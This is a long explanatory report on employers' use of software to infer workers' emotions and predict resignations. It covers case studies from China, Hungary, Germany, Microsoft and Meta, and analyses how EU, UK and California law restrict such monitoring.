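Sangfor Technologies, a network-security company in Shenzhen, developed a "behavioural perception system" that uses employees' online activity to estimate their risk of resigning. The Star's *China tech firm develops controversial IT system* (2022) gives visits to recruitment pages and emails containing job applications as examples of this activity. According to The China Project's *Chinese tech workers outraged by surveillance tool*, Chinese media traced the system to a patent that Sangfor registered in 2018. An employer that already routes staff internet traffic through its own network could run such a system without giving staff any sign of it.

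The product became widely known in February 2022, after a user of Maimai, a Chinese professional networking app, said his employer had fired him. He said the company had learned from a monitoring system that he was applying for other jobs. A picture of a system that tracked employees' intention to leave also circulated online. Reports named the employer as Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site.

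Pandaily's *Zhihu Denies Using Behavior Perception System to Monitor Employees* (2022) quotes a Zhihu spokesperson saying the company had never installed or used the system and would not use such software in the future. It also reports that Sangfor had more than 100,000 customers, but most of them may have bought only its ordinary security products.

There is good evidence that the product existed, but only an allegation that Zhihu used it to fire someone. The *Zhihu* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the company as the system's "deployer", although the description underneath says "allegedly".

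If the man's account is right, the software hurt him by being accurate, since he really was looking for another job.

Zhihu's promise did not apply to other companies that use this kind of monitoring. Two years later, Chatham House (2024), a British policy institute, still listed online-activity monitoring among the uses of AI in Chinese workplaces, alongside wearable devices and surveillance cameras.

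### Emotion analysis of phone calls

Budapest Bank in Hungary recorded its customer-service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the speakers' emotional state. The law firm CMS explains in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* that the bank stored the results with each call and used them to prevent complaints and to rate the work of the staff who handled the calls. An agent who happened to get several furious callers in one week might therefore have had to explain those calls.

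The bank had not clearly told people that it was analyzing its recordings of them. They may have known they were being recorded but not what the software inferred from the recordings.

SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine* (2022) reports that the authority noticed the analysis while investigating something else, and opened a separate case in 2021. No whistleblower seems to have been involved. By then the practice was several years old. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) gives the period under investigation as May 2018 to September 2021.

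The authority fined the bank 250 million forints. English-language reports give figures from €650,000 to €700,000, apparently because they converted or rounded the sum differently. The authority found that the bank had no valid legal basis for the analysis, had not weighed its own interests against those of the people on the calls, and lacked adequate safeguards. The official summary, the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the bank breached the right to object and that the authority ordered it to comply with the GDPR.

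These are a regulator's findings, so they are much stronger evidence than the claims about Zhihu. But they cover how the bank handled people's data, not how often the software misclassified a tired voice as angry.

The evidence about Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider and insurer, is much weaker. In September 2026, one worker told CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, how Kaiser scored its call staff for empathy. The worker evidently knew about the scoring, so the case concerns how an employer uses emotion scores rather than hidden monitoring. The account also comes from only one person, who may not know how much the scores count.

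Other staff had already complained about how Kaiser managed calls. Seven current and former nurses told CalMatters that those who spent more than 15 minutes on a call with a patient routinely faced criticism (Johnson, 2026, *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*). If an employer scored nurses on both empathy and speed, a nurse who stayed on the line with a frightened patient might raise her empathy score and still get into trouble for taking too long.

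### H&M's private notes

The largest fine in these cases was for notes that managers kept on employees' private lives, without any use of AI. From at least 2014, managers at a service centre in Nuremberg run by the clothing company H&M kept such notes on several hundred employees. Team leaders held "welcome back talks" with people returning from holiday or sick leave, and afterwards often recorded the employees' holiday experiences, symptoms or diagnoses. Some managers also recorded details from casual conversations, including family problems and religious beliefs.

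Employees knew about the conversations, but a chat about a sick child would give them little reason to expect a permanent record. The notes were on a network drive, where up to 50 managers could read some of them. According to the data protection authority in Hamburg, where the H&M subsidiary had its registered office, managers combined the notes with assessments of employees' work to build profiles and make decisions about their employment.

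In October 2019, a configuration error made the notes accessible to the whole company for several hours. The press reported it, and the authority ordered H&M to freeze the drive and hand it over. H&M supplied about 60 gigabytes of data.

A year later the authority fined H&M €35.3 million, roughly fifty times what Budapest Bank paid. The company apologised, agreed to compensate the employees, and appointed a data protection coordinator. The authority praised this response, particularly the compensation.

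H&M's notes resemble an emotion record more than one might expect, given the lack of software. With affect sensing, an employer could build a similar file without team leaders having to talk to anyone.

### Names in Microsoft's Productivity Score

Microsoft's Productivity Score, which became generally available in November 2020, measured how an organisation used Microsoft's office software. It also let administrators see figures for named individuals over 28 days, such as on how many days each person had sent email, used chat or turned on a camera in meetings. It did not infer emotions or predict resignations.

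Microsoft had described the product publicly, but the figures covered its customers' employees, and most office workers don't read the documentation for their employer's administrative software. The product showed employees' names by default, though an administrator could hide them.

In late November 2020, Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher in Vienna, drew attention on Twitter to the individual figures, and the press took up the story. Microsoft first defended the product, saying it was meant to improve people's use of technology and not to monitor work. On 1 December, about a week after Christl's posts, it announced that it would remove user names from the product and report these measures only for the organisation as a whole.

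Microsoft could fix the problem for all its customers by changing one product, whereas the Hungarian and Hamburg authorities each dealt with one employer. After the change, the underlying software still recorded who sent what and when. An employer determined to rank its staff could have looked for the same information elsewhere.

### Meta's keystroke programme

In 2026, Meta faced two disputes about monitoring its staff. One concerned the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models to perform everyday computer actions, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta launched MCI in its AI unit and announced it to employees in April.

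Staff therefore knew that MCI existed and what Meta said it was for, but at first they could not opt out. They worried that it would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. According to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), Meta had said the data were "not used for any other purpose". Employees had no obvious way to check this.

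By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. The organisers still wanted Meta to scrap MCI, and the petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, which included private conversations. Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, reported on 23 June that Meta had paused the programme. In September it was still suspended but had not been cancelled. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if MCI returned, but had not explained how it had used the data already collected.

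After weeks of protest, Meta had offered only a half-hour pause button and a chance to ask for an exemption. It suspended the monitoring only after the security failure. The protest may still have mattered, because Meta might have fixed the access settings and carried on if its employees had been content. But the leak gave Meta a reason to stop even if it disagreed with the petition.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

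The other dispute is about whether Meta used monitoring data to decide who lost their jobs. In May 2026, Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about 10% of its workforce, that it was laying them off. On 13 July, 26 of them sued anonymously in federal court in California. According to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), all 26 had taken protected leave and had asked for or received adjustments for a disability. Eight women had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four men had taken parental leave.

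The plaintiffs say Meta collected keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and emails from work devices and turned them into productivity scores. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists other alleged sources, including an internal assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own documents and messages, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI. It is unclear whether any of the keystrokes came from MCI. If they did, Meta would have broken its assurance that it used MCI data for nothing else.

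The complaint is relevant because it describes how a score that looks neutral could penalise people for being away, though none of this amounts to emotion recognition or resignation prediction. Suppose two engineers each produce 100 units of recorded activity a month, and one takes four months of parental leave. Their yearly totals are 1,200 and 800. If the company ranks people by total, the parent looks a third less productive. Dividing by months worked would give both a score of 100.

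The plaintiffs say Meta made no such correction. Even that correction wouldn't help a worker whose disability slows her down at her desk.

Meta denies the claims. Linh Doan, a personnel director at the company, said in a court declaration that human leaders chose whom to lay off, using criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure and skills. Doan also said that AI made none of the decisions and that nobody had selected a plaintiff because of leave or disability.

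Those leaders could still have relied on scores that software produced. The plaintiffs say that performance reviews, one of Meta's stated criteria, depended partly on employees' use of AI (Carrier Management, 2026). *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, a Reuters analysis by Wiessner, reports that the company also denied using employees' AI usage to identify people for layoffs or to conduct performance reviews.

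The judge, William Orrick, refused in July to halt the layoffs while the case continued. He thought the plaintiffs had raised serious questions but had not shown they were likely to win. They could not rebut Meta's account because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He also reasoned that money could later make up for lost pay and health insurance, so an emergency order was unnecessary.

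Orrick was less sure about the four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas. They had 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country, and back pay awarded a year later would not undo a forced move abroad. He asked Meta for more information before deciding on that point.

At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the former employees were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order preserving their jobs and benefits. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that he thought the claims probably belonged in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. The plaintiffs could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs in arbitration. In mid-October, the trade press was still citing the July ruling as the court's decision. Neither the ruling nor the hearing established whether Meta used AI scores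 to choose anyone for layoff.

They could learn far more from an audit than from 26 personal accounts. Suppose 2,000 employees had taken protected leave in the past year and Meta laid off 300 of them, or 15%, compared with 10% of all employees. The auditor could check whether the gap remained among people with the same job, location and earlier ratings, and whether anyone had consulted productivity scores when drawing up the layoff list. Meta holds nearly all the records needed for this, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have publicly asked current and former employees to share what they know.

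### What made employers change course

| Case | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sangfor and Zhihu | A worker's post, then the press | Zhihu denied using the system |
| Budapest Bank | A regulator investigating something else | Fine and order to comply |
| Kaiser Permanente | A worker speaking to the press | The account remains an allegation |
| H&M | An accidental internal leak, then the press | Fine, apology and compensation |
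| Microsoft | A researcher, then the press | Names removed from the product |
| Meta's MCI | Meta announced it; staff protested; an engineer found exposed data | Suspended, but not cancelled |
| Meta's layoffs | A lawsuit by 26 employees | Judge refused to halt the layoffs; claims unproven |

Employers changed most where outsiders could see what the system did. The Hamburg authority had the notes, and anyone with access to Productivity Score could check whether it showed names. In the disputes over firings, the employer had most of the evidence and could deny the claim. The denials may be true, but a worker would struggle to disprove them if they were false.

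A system can also change without helping the people it has already affected. Zhihu's promise would not give the Maimai user his job back, and making MCI optional would not restore the privacy of conversations that colleagues might have read. H&M's compensation is an exception because it was meant for employees who had already been monitored.

In these cases, people objected to secrecy, excessive data collection, poor security and possible use against staff. No one forced a change by proving that the software made too many mistakes.

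In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, distinguishes "listening", which is disclosed and aggregated, from "monitoring", which is often secret and leads to punishment. His example of listening is a company that tells staff it will look for common themes in the chat during a quarterly webinar. Qualtrics has a commercial interest in making such analysis sound acceptable, but Microsoft's redesign fits Granger's description of listening quite well, since it replaced individual figures with totals for the organisation.

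Meta's experience with MCI suggests that disclosure is not enough. Meta announced the programme and gave a non-punitive purpose, but more than 1,800 people still objected. At first they had no way to refuse, and they had little reason to trust that the purpose would stay the same. Granger similarly advises employers to show that they act on ordinary surveys before they collect data passively.

Granger also says that language models can now detect how strongly employees feel about an issue and what they intend to do, and that combining comments, surveys and behavioural data better predicts who will leave. This is a vendor's claim, but it shows why the next dispute may be about archived chat messages that staff have forgotten writing.

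### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Researchers can study only the covert monitoring that someone has discovered, and careless employers are more likely to be caught. Suppose 1,000 companies secretly monitor their staff's moods. The 900 careful ones each have a 1% chance of exposure, and the 100 careless ones each have a 20% chance. On average, the public will hear about 9 careful companies and 20 careless ones. Nearly 70% of the known cases will involve careless companies, although only 10% of the companies are careless.

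H&M might still be keeping its notes on employees if nobody had misconfigured the drive that held them. Such cases are a poor guide to how often employers who monitor covertly have bad security, because good security helps keep other employers out of the news.

Long-running programmes are also over-represented. If a programme has a 5% chance of being exposed each year, it has a 23% chance over five years. H&M's notes went back at least five years, and the Hungarian investigation covered more than three. A company that scored its staff's voices for six months before a round of redundancies, then deleted everything, would probably never appear in a list like this.

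The authority discovered Budapest Bank's analysis only by chance, even though the bank had been recording calls with members of the public for years. This is especially worrying because even fewer outsiders might notice when a company analyses only its staff's internal messages.

Suspicion doesn't necessarily lead to a public case either. Wiessner reports that most American workers have signed arbitration agreements, which stop them from joining a class action or taking a claim to a jury. Arbitration is also confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers but is not involved in the Meta case, points out that someone who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates cannot tell other employees.

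The lawsuit against Meta became public through a narrow exception that lets workers ask a court for a temporary order. In one of the few other American cases, job applicants allege that Workday's software filtered them out by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. They can sue in open court because they never signed an arbitration agreement with the company. American court records may therefore contain more about how software affects applicants than how it affects employees.

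Geography also affects which cases become public. Both fines came from European authorities with the power to demand records and publish their decisions. In a country without such an authority, a similar system might come to light only through an anonymous post and remain an allegation, like the one about Zhihu. Reporters also have more reason to cover Meta or Microsoft than a warehouse with 80 staff.

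No union is known to have uncovered any of these systems, but this doesn't show that unions are ineffective. If a union or works council persuades an employer to drop emotion monitoring before it starts, there is no scandal to report, so the success is missing from the record, as is monitoring that was never discovered.

The known cases probably involve more harm than the typical one, because journalists are unlikely to report on a company that secretly measured morale, found nothing interesting and deleted the data. They show what can go wrong and what makes an employer stop, but not how common covert monitoring is or how often it leads to a backlash.

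A regulator could get a much better estimate of how common undisclosed emotion scoring is by inspecting employers at random, as tax authorities do with some of their audits. If inspectors examined the software and data of 400 randomly chosen large companies and found undisclosed emotion scoring in 12, the estimate would be 3%, give or take about two percentage points. Inspectors would still miss well-hidden systems, but they could find others without waiting for a misconfigured drive to expose them.

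## What does European law forbid?

The European Union bans most software that infers employees' emotions from their faces, voices or bodies. It does not ban resignation scores, and the ban probably doesn't cover software that infers emotions from written messages. Employers who use those tools must still comply with data protection law, and many will have further duties from December 2027.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

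The AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies directly in every EU country, bans a few uses of AI and permits others, which it calls high-risk, on certain conditions. Article 5(1)(f), whose text the Future of Life Institute publishes online, bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

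It is illegal to sell such a system for use at work or to use one there. According to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act's bans, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most companies the higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explains how the European Commission interprets the ban and gives examples of prohibited and permitted uses. In its reading, "workplace" includes home offices, cars and building sites, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

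| Banned | Not covered by the ban |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' anger by webcam and voice | A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice |
| A supermarket's cameras track how happy its staff are | A supermarket's cameras look for suspicious customers without tracking staff |
| Software infers the mood of a team from its video calls | A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile at the camera |
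| Software infers emotions from how someone types | Software infers emotions from what someone writes |

Employers can easily exploit some of these distinctions. A call centre that is barred from scoring its agents' anger can still score their customers' anger and rank the agents by it. Budapest Bank used its call analysis partly to rate staff, and an employer could still get much of that information by analysing only the customer's side of the call.

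The guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, if the results never reach the personnel department and cannot affect the agent's job. The Act contains no such exception. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

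WELD's cameras would almost certainly be illegal in an EU office, even if managers saw only team averages, because the software scores each person's face before averaging the scores. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover systems that analyse the general noise and mood level of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions.

The law is less clear when emotion inference is a minor feature of a product bought for something else. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of a program that transcribes meetings but can also infer the speakers' emotions. An employer who never opens that feature might not know it exists, and so might not switch it off.

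### The medical and safety exception

The Commission reads the exception narrowly. Medical use means therapy with certified medical devices, or help for people with particular needs, such as autistic employees who find it hard to read colleagues' emotions. It does not include checking the workforce for stress, burnout or depression. Most wellbeing programmes that vendors propose would therefore be illegal if they inferred emotions from faces, voices or heart rates, whatever the employer's motives.

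Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't invoke it to prevent theft or fraud. An employer could monitor stress in people who handle dangerous machines or chemicals, where a lapse could injure someone. Even then, the employer must first consider less intrusive methods, limit the monitoring to the people and times that need it, and not use the data to judge anyone's work.

Fatigue and pain fall outside the ban because the Act treats them as physical states, not emotions. An employer can therefore use a wristband to estimate whether a lorry driver is tired, but not whether an office worker is anxious, even though the software may use the same pulse readings for both. A vendor might rename its "low mood" score "low energy" to get around this. Under the guidelines, calling an emotion an "attitude" doesn't avoid the ban, and a court would probably treat this relabelling the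 same way.

### Does the ban cover messages?

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans inferring emotions but does not specify the kind of data involved. Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Based on this definition, the Commission concludes that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data.

On this reading, an employer may use a program that labels Mei's messages "frustrated" based on her choice of words. The employer would break the law if the program inferred her frustration from her typing rhythm, because that is biometric data. Mei might reasonably feel that her words are more private than her typing rhythm.

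The Commission limits the ban to biometric data for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which apply only to such data. A worker could reply that lawmakers chose not to use the narrower term "emotion recognition system" in the ban. The Act also gives the imbalance of power between employer and employee as a reason for the ban, and that imbalance is the same whichever data the employer analyses. Until the Court of Justice rules, employers will probably rely on the guidelines. But the guidelines' example of permitted text analysis is finding the tone of an article, which is very different from scoring every message an employee sends.

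### Does it cover an intention to resign?

The definition mentions "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore considers it unclear whether an employer may infer from an employee's face in meetings that she intends to resign. The Act's explanation of the ban, in Recital 44, supports either reading. Legislators warn there about systems that infer "emotions or intentions", then call for a ban on those that detect people's "emotional state".

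In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions, and the law firm Freshfields takes this as confirmation that it does. The Dutch data protection authority agrees. But a company facing a large fine could argue that a regulator can't punish it for something the article doesn't mention.

Whether the law also forbids inferring intentions matters little for a system like WELD's, which infers emotions first and then uses them to predict who will leave. The first step is illegal either way. The question would matter for a neural network that produced a resignation score directly from video, without calculating any emotions.

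A score based on pay, promotions and length of service uses no biometric data, so the ban doesn't apply to it on any of these readings. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(c), might occasionally apply. It prohibits scoring people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to their behaviour. An employer who scored staff on their private social media posts and then refused them promotion would risk breaching this ban.

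### When is a resignation score high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 4(b) covers systems intended for decisions about promotion, termination or the terms of someone's work, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or for monitoring and evaluating their performance and behaviour. It does not mention predicting resignations, so whether a system that predicts them is high-risk depends on how its predictions are meant to be used.

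The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "decisions" broadly, to include failing to promote someone and decisions that a manager formally makes while relying significantly on the software. Mondaq's *The EU's new high risk AI rulebook* mentions systematic reliance on "automated risk flags", a term that fits many resignation scores.

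The table uses the example of Omar, the radiographer with a 70% chance of resigning, and applies the draft to the ways his hospital might plan to use such scores.

| Intended use of the score | Is the system high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets a raise | Yes, because pay is a term of the job |
| Choosing people for redundancy | Yes |
| Keeping likely leavers off long projects | Probably, because it allocates tasks by predicted behaviour |
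| Allocating places on an optional course | Only if the course affects promotion, pay or job security |
| Deciding whom to ask how work is going | Unclear |
| Forecasting how many radiographers to recruit | Probably not, if nobody sees individual scores |

A friendly conversation doesn't change the terms of Omar's job. But a program that reviews his record every week to predict what he will do arguably monitors and evaluates his behaviour, which would be enough.

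The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems*. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including by predicting their behaviour, and a resignation score is a clear example. A vendor is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption by saying that its score only helps managers prepare for a conversation.

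A product's classification depends on its intended purpose, so a vendor can describe it as a tool for conversations only. If an employer then uses it to choose people for redundancy, Article 25 can make the employer responsible for the developer's normal duties.

### What the high-risk duties require, and when

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that builds its own resignation model is the developer and must do all this. An employer that buys one must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months.

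Article 26(7), the provision most relevant to covert monitoring, requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This rule does not apply yet. Once it does, secretly scoring a workforce as HP did would break it if the employer used the scores for a purpose on the list. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them.

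These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, the National Law Review reports. The amending law left the ban on inferring emotions in place.

The delay also extends an exemption for systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the duties generally apply to these systems only once their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline. A private company that buys a resignation model before December 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged might therefore never have to meet the duties, which would give it an incentive to keep an outdated model.

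The classification guidelines were also late. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on them until 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. Some answers in Omar's table could therefore change.

### What data protection law already requires

The GDPR already applies to resignation scores and message analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives the text of the amending law, confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

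An employer needs a lawful basis for using personal data. Since employees' consent is rarely valid, most employers would rely on their "legitimate interests". This requires a genuine interest, such as keeping staff. The employer must also show that it needs the data for that purpose and that the employees' interests don't outweigh its own.

Poor accuracy weakens the company's case at the second step. If a model flags 70 people who will leave but also 180 who will stay, a regulator can ask why the company didn't offer everyone flexible hours or run an anonymous survey instead. A more accurate model would be easier to defend as necessary, but it would intrude more on the people it scored, so the company would find the third step harder to pass.

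Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A company that relies on a legitimate interest to process such data also needs one of the grounds in Article 9, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. WELD's software matched each face to a named employee, so in the EU it would have used biometric data in this sense.

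It is less clear whether a mood score is health data. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can belong to a special category. A program that looks for signs of depression in messages would therefore process health data, even if no doctor had made a diagnosis, but a general score for "positivity" might not count. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority treated emotional analysis of voices as ordinary personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but still told the bank to stop it.

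Before starting anything likely to put people's rights at high risk, an employer must assess the risks in writing. Regulators' signs of high risk include scoring people, monitoring them systematically and using data about people in a weak position. A resignation score usually involves at least two of these. The employer writes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it, so its staff may never learn what is in it.

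The GDPR also makes secret monitoring hard to justify. Employers must tell staff what data they collect and why, and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A company that archived emails to catch leaks would probably break the rule on reuse if it later searched them for signs that employees planned to resign. An employee can also ask for a copy of her data, including her score, but this helps only if she suspects that a score exists.

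Human rights law allows secret monitoring in rare cases. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted ten days of hidden cameras at a supermarket's checkouts because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the court ruled against Romania for failing to protect an engineer whose employer had read his private messages without properly warning him. Predicting who might resign is much closer to reading an employee's messages than to investigating theft, because resigning is not misconduct.

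Even open monitoring can go too far. Clifford Chance's *Monitoring in the workplace* (2022) mentions a Dutch employee who refused to keep his webcam on for as long as he was logged in. His employer dismissed him, and a court awarded him around €75,000.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Employers could apparently avoid this rule by having a manager approve whatever the software recommended.

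The Court of Justice made that much harder in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

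A company that sells resignation scores could be in SCHUFA's position. If its client dismisses people largely because of their scores, the seller may legally be making the decision. The same reasoning should apply to an employer that calculates scores itself, although the Court's case involved two separate companies.

The ruling has limits. In the SCHUFA case, a low score almost always led to refusal, whereas a good manager considers much else about an employee. The decision must also have a serious effect on the employee. Losing a job clearly qualifies, being invited to a meeting doesn't, and being passed over for a raise is somewhere in between.

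It can also be hard to prove that managers relied on a score. Suppose they choose 50 of 500 employees for redundancy, and 45 of those are among the 50 with the highest scores. A random choice would include about five of those high scorers. But the managers may have been responding to the same absences that raised the scores. The employer could test this by asking managers to write down their choices before they see the scores, then counting how many they change afterwards.

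If Article 22 applies, the employer can use the score only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the employee explicitly consents. Resignation scores don't easily meet any of these conditions. If one is met, the employee generally has a right to have a person review the decision and to contest it. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the Court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the software actually used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

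### Stricter rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery services. Article 7 bars their automated systems from processing any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". The rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers the text messages that the AI Act probably doesn't cover. Platforms also may not process private conversations or collect data while someone isn't working or offering to work.

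Platforms also may not predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union. The directive's examples all concern collective rights, so extending this ban to resignation scores would be a bold reading, though one could argue for it because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

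EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses this deadline, workers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The directive doesn't protect ordinary office workers, so a courier may have better legal protection from mood analysis than someone who answers phones for the same company.

### What works councils can block

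In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule even if the employer doesn't intend to use the technology for monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can also bring in an expert at the employer's cost when it has to assess AI.

French employers must consult their staff committee about new technology and wait for the consultation to finish, but they can go ahead even if the committee objects. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools because staff had started using them in a pilot before the consultation had finished.

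These powers matter most for tools that the AI Act permits. A works council can't approve facial mood tracking that the Act bans, but it can refuse message analysis, or accept resignation scores on the condition that nobody uses them in redundancies. The Act expressly allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers better than it does.

### Britain

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act's ban doesn't apply to a British employer who monitors staff in Britain. The main limits come from the UK's own version of the GDPR. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on monitoring workers in 2022 and a final version in October 2023.

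Under the guidance, employers should have a clear purpose for monitoring, choose the least intrusive way to achieve it, inform staff and assess the risks first. They should monitor covertly only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime, and senior managers should authorise it. Secretly scoring people's moods to predict who might leave would be very hard to justify under that exception.

The regulator has enforced similar principles against a related technology. Personnel Today's *New warning over use of AI as emotional recognition arrives* reports that the regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to record when leisure-centre staff came to work. The company had not shown why it couldn't use something simpler, such as identity cards. An employer would find it even harder to show that it needed to scan faces for emotions.

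Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. It lets companies make significant decisions by software alone in more situations, provided people can learn about the decision, contest it and ask for human review. Tighter limits still apply to special categories of data.

### Proposals to protect all employees

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. Parliament wanted the law to give all workers many of the protections that platform workers have, including the ban on processing data about their emotional or psychological states. It also wanted people, not software, to make decisions about hiring, dismissal and pay.

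The Parliament can't start the legislative process itself, so its request changes nothing for employees yet. The Commission has consulted unions and employers' organisations on algorithmic management as part of a planned Quality Jobs Act, which it aimed to propose by the end of 2026. Even if a directive were agreed quickly, it would probably take years to affect workplaces, because member states would need time to write it into their own laws.

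### Four systems under EU law

| System | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Facial mood tracking | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons | Likely to be unlawful as well |
| Sentiment analysis of messages | Probably not banned; high-risk if it evaluates individuals | Needs notice, a lawful basis and usually a risk assessment |
| Driver fatigue alerts | Not emotion recognition; high-risk if used to evaluate drivers | Often lawful if limited to safety |
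| Resignation score from personnel records | Not banned; high-risk if used for pay, promotion or redundancy | As for messages, plus Article 22 if managers rely heavily on it |

An employer can make message analysis much safer by looking for common themes across a large department without scoring individuals. The GDPR would still apply because the employer would be processing people's messages, but the system would be less likely to count as high-risk.

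EU vehicle safety rules, which require drowsiness warnings in new cars and lorries, offer a model for fatigue alerts. The system must process the data inside the vehicle, delete them immediately and not give them to anyone else. A haulage company that instead sends each alert to head office and uses the alerts to rank drivers will find this harder to justify under the GDPR, and from December 2027 its system may also count as high-risk.

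Whether a resignation score is lawful can depend as much on its data as on its use. A company may lawfully predict departures from length of service and time since promotion. If it also includes each employee's average facial valence, it has to infer their emotions to calculate it, and the ban applies even if the added data makes no difference to the prediction.

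## What do United States and Chinese law forbid?

Starting in January 2027, a California law will ban employers from using AI surveillance to infer employees' emotions. Most other American employees have no such protection, and no federal law requires employers to tell staff about resignation scores. China's privacy law has stricter general rules than those in most of the United States, but it doesn't specifically ban emotion-monitoring or resignation-prediction software, and there are few known cases of regulators enforcing it against employers.

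### California's ban on inferring emotions

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. *AB 1883* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, reproduces the enacted text. The law bars employers, including public bodies, from using workplace surveillance tools that rely on AI to recognise, infer or predict emotional states, or to collect neural data (measurements of activity in the brain or nerves). The text sets no start date, so California's usual date of 1 January applies.

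The ban is broader than Europe's in one respect. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications, so it covers software that infers Mei's mood from her choice of words. It also has no exception for consent. But it protects only employees, so a company could still score the faces of job applicants, and a call centre could probably still score its customers' voices.

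Some aerospace and defence work is exempt, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

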